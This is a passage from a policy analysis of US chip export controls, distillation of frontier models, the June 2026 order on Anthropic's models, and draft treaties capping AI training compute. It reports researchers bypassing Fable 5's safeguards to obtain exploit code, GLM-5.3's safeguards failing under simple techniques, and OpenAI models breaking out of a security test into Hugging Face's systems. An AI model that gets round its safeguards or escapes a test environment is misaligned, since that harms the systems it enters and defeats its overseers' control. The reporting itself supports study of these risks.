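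Data centers that already supply more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the department's trade blacklist.

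The rule's origins show how hard it is for a government to keep accepting the downsides of denying technology to challengers. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, but that Commerce, which was in charge, had not. Trump called both positions acceptable.

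Chinese officials condemned the rule the day after its release. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The next day Nvidia promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identity and location (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

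On 3 December, senators from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling, the company's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

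### Smuggled and rented compute

Estimates of smuggling vary widely because the sales go unreported. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Nvidia legally sold China around a million H20s that year, but the H20 is a far weaker chip. If all 140,000 smuggled chips were H100s, which have the same TPP as the H200, they would have added almost as much processing power as the H20s.

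Prosecutions give a lower limit on the scale of chip smuggling. In one case the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, the defendants had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips.

Rented compute may be a larger leak than smuggling. Megaspeed made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, according to reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), while 140,000 smuggled chips at $30,000 each would be worth $4.2 billion. The figures don't cover the same period, and some of Megaspeed's chips may not have served Chinese customers. Officials have investigated whether some of the chips went to China itself. Megaspeed says it obeys export laws, and Huang told Congress that it did not divert chips to China, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress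 ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Renting also makes it harder to estimate China's share of the world's compute. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 15 percent of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it knew of was in China and 75 percent was in the United States. Its list covered only a small part of the world's total, and Chinese companies had become more secretive about their machines. Epoch also counted computers by location, so a Malaysian data center serving Chinese customers did not add to China's share. Chinese companies could probably use more compute than was located in China.

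Chips rented abroad are easier to cut off than smuggled ones. The owner can end a customer's access in a day, while chips that have already reached China will keep running until they break or become obsolete.

### What China can make itself

China is strongest in ordinary chips and weakest in the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC could process the equivalent of about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers a month at the end of September 2026, up from 1.02 million a year earlier, but most of that capacity is for older kinds of chip. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints advanced chips in multiple passes on older machines. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made this way, which surprised many American officials.

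Chinese engineers have also worked on their own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Former ASML engineers had helped build it. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to Tao, the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang still named the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck in November 2026.

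Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Chinese companies were making HBM2, a high-bandwidth memory standard about eight years old, and planned to ship the newer HBM3 by 2026. The established makers had already moved on to improved versions of HBM3. A Chinese packaging company also says it has developed ways to join processors and memory for high-performance computers.

Huawei's main problem is the number of chips it can make. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's H200 as only slightly better than Huawei's Ascend 910C, but they cite estimates that Huawei's production was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei could still make more chips each year while falling further behind Nvidia. For example, if Nvidia quadrupled its production over those two years, Huawei's would grow by about two-thirds under these estimates.

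### Whether controls widen the gap or speed up substitution

Supporters of the controls can point to statements by Chinese developers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Xiang expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive.

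A B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it provides only 5.16 times as much per dollar. A company limited to H20s could in principle match the TPP of 10,000 B300s with 236,000 H20s, if it could get and power that many. TPP also exaggerates the gap for some uses. The B300 gets its high score from 4-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for much of the work in training a model, and the H20 has fast memory, which makes it useful for running models.

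Nvidia's Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei by giving it a protected market, while Anthropic's Amodei says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a financial interest, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

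Their disagreement depends partly on whether China's chipmakers lack customers or production capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want 100,000 chips and domestic factories can make only 20,000. If China can also import 80,000, its companies get five times as much compute and the domestic factories still sell everything they make. Imports would hurt those factories only if the factories could make more chips than the remaining customers wanted.

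Huawei's low output suggests that capacity has been the main limit, which favours Amodei's position for now. But companies decide years in advance whether to build a factory, and they will invest more if they expect foreign competitors to stay out. China's government seems to agree, since in 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after the United States had agreed to its sale. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

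It is hard to know how much of China's effort the controls caused, because China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015. The controls gave private companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips, but the government would probably have spent heavily anyway.

There is better evidence that the controls changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, the average number of weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around chip controls. After 2022,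 Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into ways of running and adapting models with less compute. The study shows only a correlation, and Chinese companies might have adopted open models and methods that need less compute anyway to compete with better-funded American companies.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the gap in chip performance will last long, and cite Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from foreign competitors. That comparison probably understates how hard chips are to copy. Samuel Slater could memorize the design of a spinning machine and rebuild it with American craftsmen, but building an EUV machine takes thousands of specialized suppliers, and a chip factory needs many other machines too. The leaders are also still improving their chips, so by the time a copy of today's best machine works, the chips it makes will be outdated. This difficulty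 is a reason to prefer controls on machines to controls on chips, because China can get chips through many sellers and data centers, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines.

Neither kind of control stops Chinese companies from using models that others have trained. Jin and colleagues found that developers in China widely adopted American open models.

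## Withholding the most capable AI models

A challenger that cannot get enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to use someone else's. Developers and governments can try to prevent this by limiting who may use a model. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to do this for the first time, requiring a licence before foreigners could use two of Anthropic's models. It withdrew the order after 18 days. Limits on access are hard to maintain because competitors can train their own models on a model's answers and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download.

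### Degrees of access

| Who has access | What a challenger can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Nothing, unless it steals the weights or hires the staff | Complete |
| Selected partners | Nothing, unless it is a partner | Chooses partners, monitors use, ends access |
| Paying customers | Ask questions, build products, train another model on the answers | Filters requests, monitors use, closes accounts |
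| Everyone, through published weights | Run, study and alter the model, remove its safeguards, pass on copies | Almost none |

Paying customers send text to the developer's computers and get text back, but they never receive the model's weights, so the developer can refuse a request or withdraw the model.

A developer can also sell a model while withholding one of its abilities. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block exchanges that might help an attacker. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organizations that defend important software.

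### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

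*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this view, the order was a last resort against a company that cared more about keeping its product on sale than about safety.

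In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models from being sold, because no developer can make unbreakable safeguards. It later tested eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says that all of them could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from China. The government could still reasonably worry that people who had found one way around the safeguards would find a more dangerous one.

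The order also had a weak legal basis, because it was unclear what Anthropic was exporting or releasing to foreigners:

- **The weights** are the clearest case, but customers never receive them. Rozenshtein points out that controlling only the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.
- **The answers** might count as technology if they contained information needed to build something already under control, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter named the models, not any kind of answer.
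- **Use of the model** resembles the use of other online software. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that this was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power.

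Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects a possible defence of the order, that selling access to a model might amount to releasing the technology because customers can use the model's answers to train a competing one. The essay says the regulations do not treat potential access as a release. They also exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Another problem was that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. The chip rule of November 2026 avoids most of this difficulty because it restricts sales of chips to data centers, and selling a chip abroad is plainly an export.

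Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce let selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model. The same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models to a small group of partners first. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

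Anthropic also promised to let the government test new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide compute for government research. These promises fit an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Developers can't tell from these promises what would lead to another ban. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models, but only after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

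Without a clear standard, it is hard to rule out favouritism. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that some people suspected the directive was connected to the Pentagon's February decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, but the government could have reduced the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

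### How distillation works

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, which they train on the large models' outputs. A competitor can do the same with a model it has access to:

1. **Get access.** Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.
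2. **Ask questions.** The developer sends tens of thousands of prompts that concentrate on a valuable ability, such as writing software.
3. **Collect the answers.** Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful. The developer can also have the stronger model grade its own model's work, and use the grades as rewards in training.
4. **Train on them.** The developer's model learns to predict these answers in the same way as ordinary text. If it gave the correct next token a probability of p, its penalty is −ln p, which is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and only 0.1 when p is 0.9. Reducing the total penalty makes the model more likely to write what the stronger model would have written.

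Selling access therefore transfers part of a model's ability. The buyer keeps what its own model has learned even if the seller closes the account. But the buyer's model learns only from the questions the buyer asked and the answers the safeguards let through, and it must be fairly capable to start with.

Distillation is attractive because it takes little money and compute, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic says operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, they would have collected about 58 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed price of $25 per million. Training a model once on that much text takes only about 0.6 percent as much compute as training it on 10 trillion tokens. However, distillation does not replace the much larger training run that comes before it.

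### How much distillation explains

Most of the public evidence on the scale of distillation comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It accused Alibaba in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, collects the figures:

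| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, some of which pointed to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

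The American government has made broader claims. In September 2026 three security agencies issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of that month.

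Good evidence suggests that Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale, but the evidence that this explains most of their progress is much weaker. Outsiders have not verified the counts, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The two American models came out after mid-2025, so they could have helped only with later versions.

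The charge against Moonshot's Kimi K3 model has a similar weakness. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). He left out three days in June when Fable 5 was also available, and a developer can add distilled answers late in training. Still, less than three weeks of access cannot account for most of the work on Kimi K3. Distillation of older Claude and GPT models, which the agencies also allege, could have contributed more.

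In an April White House memorandum, Kratsios said foreign companies could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). SCSP adds that Chinese engineers have made advances of their own, and that test scores cannot separate these advances from the effects of distillation.

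Companies can make distillation harder by looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions, checking customers' identities and sharing what they find with each other. Looking at accounts one by one is not enough. Alibaba's alleged campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over about 45 days, averaging only 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary customer might have. The security agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but a company that suspects the wrong customer would give an honest customer worse answers.

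American companies disagree about how far the government should go. On 24 July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged the government not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized copying, according to Caixin Global (2026). A House committee had already approved a bill that would authorize sanctions on companies that extract American models' abilities, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains. Sanctions might deter a large company with foreign customers, but they could not remove what its models had already learned.

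### Open-weight models and the Kimi K3 test

Open-weight models are the biggest obstacle to withholding AI from challengers, because a challenger can download one without distilling anything. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 5.6 terabytes, or the memory of about 40 Nvidia H200s. At half a byte each, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, they would fit on ten H200s, which a small company could rent.

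Before Moonshot published the weights, two government bodies tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released their results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran two tests:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at such tasks. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.
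- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten tries is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker can keep trying, and at a 10 percent success rate, ten independent attempts would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation had a deliberate route through the network, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

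The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions would have been less useful to an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's results may have been weaker because distillation passed on general ability but not skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many of the answers that Moonshot would have needed, which would fit this explanation.

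The gap in this one area soon narrowed. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and on 29 September Anthropic warned that the model could build complete exploits without human help, as its own Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of tests. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. By then Anthropic had moved on to Mythos 5, so the open models had caught up with an older version.

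A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours and bring it back with a new classifier. Z.ai can publish a safer version of GLM-5.3, but it cannot see how people use the old version or make them delete it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that once weights are public, export controls can work only at other chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since everyone who runs a model needs them.

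### The dispute over restricted release

The safety case for restricted release does not require a lasting monopoly. A model that can find unknown flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, but defenders need time to repair what it finds. Fasano and colleagues say Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who never had access to the model. A developer can also widen restricted access later, but it cannot undo the publication of a dangerous model.

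Critics object that restricted release gives a few companies and officials power over everyone else by letting them decide who gets the best tools. A partner can use those tools to get ahead of competitors as well as to repair software. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes access to frontier models as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. In June, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were American. If AI becomes essential to defending power grids and banks, a government that controls access could pressure other countries without attacking them. The danger is greatest when a company keeps its best model to itself, because outsiders may not know what it can do.

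Open weights protect against this because nobody can switch them off. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a security test and got into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, The Decoder reported. Little public evidence so far suggests that open-weight models have caused disasters. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. That is a short time, though, and victims often don't know what software an attacker used.

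Whether it makes sense to withhold a model depends heavily on what other developers do. Suppose a six-month delay deprives would-be users of 10 units of benefit, and immediate publication has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of damage that defenders could have prevented with the extra time. The delay prevents an expected loss of 20 units, so it is worthwhile. But if there is a 60 percent chance that another developer will publish an equally capable model at once, the delay prevents an expected loss of only 8 units, which is less than the benefit users lose.

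This favours short delays that give defenders time to act, at least while Chinese developers keep publishing models only months behind the best. It does not favour restrictions like the June order, which had no published standard or end date and also took the model away from defenders. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Only days before the order, Anthropic's Amodei had also called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism.

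But countries that rely on open weights still depend on someone else's decision to publish them. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and might impose sanctions within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Moonshot and Z.ai could also decide, or be told by Beijing, not to publish their next models. People who had downloaded the old ones could keep using them, but those models would fall further behind each year.

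## Banning independent AI development and restricting computers

To stop challengers from training their own models, an entrenched power would have to ban independent AI development and control the computers that could be used for it, as well as withhold its own models. The most detailed plan for such a ban comes from researchers who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Their plan would become harder to enforce every year unless it also stopped the research that makes AI cheaper to train. A government that wanted no competitors could use the same powers the plan requires.

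### What a ban would have to contain

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members agree not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty's main tool is a training compute threshold, a legal limit on how much computation developers may use to train a model without permission.

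| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Inspectors must approve it, and only approved methods are legal |
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Illegal |
| Further training of an older model | More than 10²³ operations | Illegal |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Legal only in a monitored data center |

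Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster of this size would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, enough to enter the monitored range, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the main limit.

Governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared data centers and register every chip. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code and data on site before any training run in the monitored range, and either country's inspectors could block the run. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because few companies make them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

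The research limits cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across small clusters, and better AI chips. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview AI researchers and track where they worked. The draft treats this monitoring as manageable because the leading AI companies have only around 5,000 technical staff. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a violator, members could sabotage its computers, seize them or destroy them by military force.

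Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. They think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt lasting decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. They set the limit below the level of existing models because developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the limit allows.

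They also want to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once trained, it could run on only a few chips. Even a government that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026).

Existing laws are far less strict than a ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a European rule that gives developers extra safety duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers to report their own figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals for an outright ban, with limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

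### Why the limits would have to keep falling

Better training methods (algorithmic progress) lower the compute needed for a given level of ability. Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, cites estimates that they cut the requirement by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train when the ban begins. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach a limit L after ln(10²⁶ ÷ L) ÷ ln(r) years.

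| Yearly reduction in compute | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 10²² are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

At the slower of Barnett's rates, the dangerous model would fit under the treaty's main limit after 4.2 years. After 8.4 years, someone could train it in a week on 16 unregistered H100s. At the faster rate, these periods shrink to 1.1 and 2.2 years.

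More evidence supports the slower rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 from the growing length of tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compares models of similar ability and finds reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls this method "quite unreliable". All these estimates are based on models from 2025 or earlier, so progress may be faster now.

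The example also makes several assumptions:

- Progress continues at a constant rate after the ban begins, and violators know the best methods.
- Better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It estimates that two changes account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more at larger scales. If later advances are similar, the limits would last longer than the table suggests.
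- Violators don't get better chips. If chips improved, a small cluster could do more operations in a week. The draft counts chips by their performance to prevent this, but the limit would then catch smaller and smaller purchases. By total processing performance, five of Nvidia's B300s already exceed it.

A ban on research would change the result more than any of these. If it slowed progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, the compute needed for the model would take about 25 years to fall to 10²⁴ operations and 51 years to fall to 10²². If it stopped progress, better methods would never undermine the limits. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. At a rate of 1.2 a year, a single secret discovery of that size would shorten the 25 years by almost 11.

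Forbidden research is harder to detect than forbidden training, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections and that governments could hide their own programmes. Restrictions on people would also achieve much less if AI did the research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, on the grounds that in August 2025 these did not seem able to speed up AI development much. AI models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so inspectors would also have to check what people used them for.

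### Finding hidden computers

As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, inspectors must look for smaller buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably spot data centers with about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts and have conspicuous cooling equipment. One automated system for finding data centers in satellite images identified every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

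By the draft treaty's figures, 10,000 H100s would need about 117 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Once better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁴, 100 H100s could do the job in the same time. At the slower of Barnett's rates, that reduction would take 4.2 years, and it would shrink a project that satellites could probably find to the size of a shipping container.

Sales records would help inspectors find some of these chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest but might still miss around a million. That would be enough for many hidden clusters, though the missing chips would gradually become obsolete if all new chips were registered.

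Besides finding the chips, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software can tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on operators who are trying to evade detection. Chips that counted their own operations and resisted tampering would be more useful for a treaty, but manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy enough of them. Until then, the draft relies on inspectors and cameras, and would require owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check.

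### Earlier attempts to control general-purpose machines

If the limits fell far enough, they would cover ordinary computers. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in a 2011 talk, "The Coming War on General Computation", that such restrictions cannot work without turning computers against their owners. A general-purpose computer can run any program that its memory and speed allow. Engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except the ones a government or company dislikes. They can instead install software that monitors the computer for forbidden programs, but it has to be hidden from the owner or hard to remove, because otherwise the owner would delete it.

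Doctorow's main example was copyright. In 2005 Sony BMG sold music CDs that secretly installed copy-protection software on customers' computers. People kept copying music despite the software. It also hid certain files from the computer's owner, and virus writers soon used it to hide their own files.

His argument is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, because a government can count chips in big data centers without inspecting anyone's laptop, but it gets stronger as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues accept this. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their reasons for restricting research instead.

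American export controls on strong encryption, which classed it as a weapon until 1996, did not apply within the United States, so Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys there and one with 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with his laboratory's computers. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the code of PGP, a strong encryption program, from printed books, which the export rules did not cover.

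The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products by several years, but they did not keep it from foreigners who wanted it. They also left a weakness that was still present in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

The US government also tried to build access into hardware. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of a key to every chip. Investigators with legal authorization could combine the halves and listen to calls. Buying the chip was voluntary, and most people preferred encryption that the government could not open. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified a chip's key, which let them keep the encryption while blocking the government's access.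 The government sold few chips outside its own agencies and dropped the plan within a few years.

Proposals to make AI chips report on their use resemble Clipper, whose chip anyone could replace with free software. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, because no software can substitute for 10,000 of them.

From 1983, Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania, for openly political reasons, made people register their typewriters with the police and hand in a sample of the type every year. Worn letters differ slightly between machines, so the police could try to match an anonymous leaflet to its typewriter. They could also refuse permission to anyone they considered dangerous, and owners could not lend their machines.

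Romania had very little underground publishing in the 1980s, while Poles produced thousands of underground titles. The register probably contributed to this, but Romanians had many other reasons to fear the secret police, so its separate effect is unknown. The dissident Doina Cornea still reached Romanians by smuggling letters abroad, which Radio Free Europe broadcast back into the country. Despite the register, Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after street protests broke out and the army changed sides.

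The chips for a large training run are physical objects that the police can register more easily than typewriters. A trained model is information that anyone can copy, so it spreads as easily as the encryption program PGP did.

### Restraint or protection from competition

The powers that could prevent a dangerous technology could also protect a ruler from challengers:

| Power | Use for safety | Use by a ruler |
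|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Find forbidden training | See who could build a competing AI, and take their chips |
| Approval of training runs | Keep out dangerous methods | Refuse opponents and favour friends |
| Limits on research | Keep dangerous AI expensive | Stop universities and foreign companies from catching up |
| Tracking of researchers | Discover secret projects | Stop experts from working for challengers |
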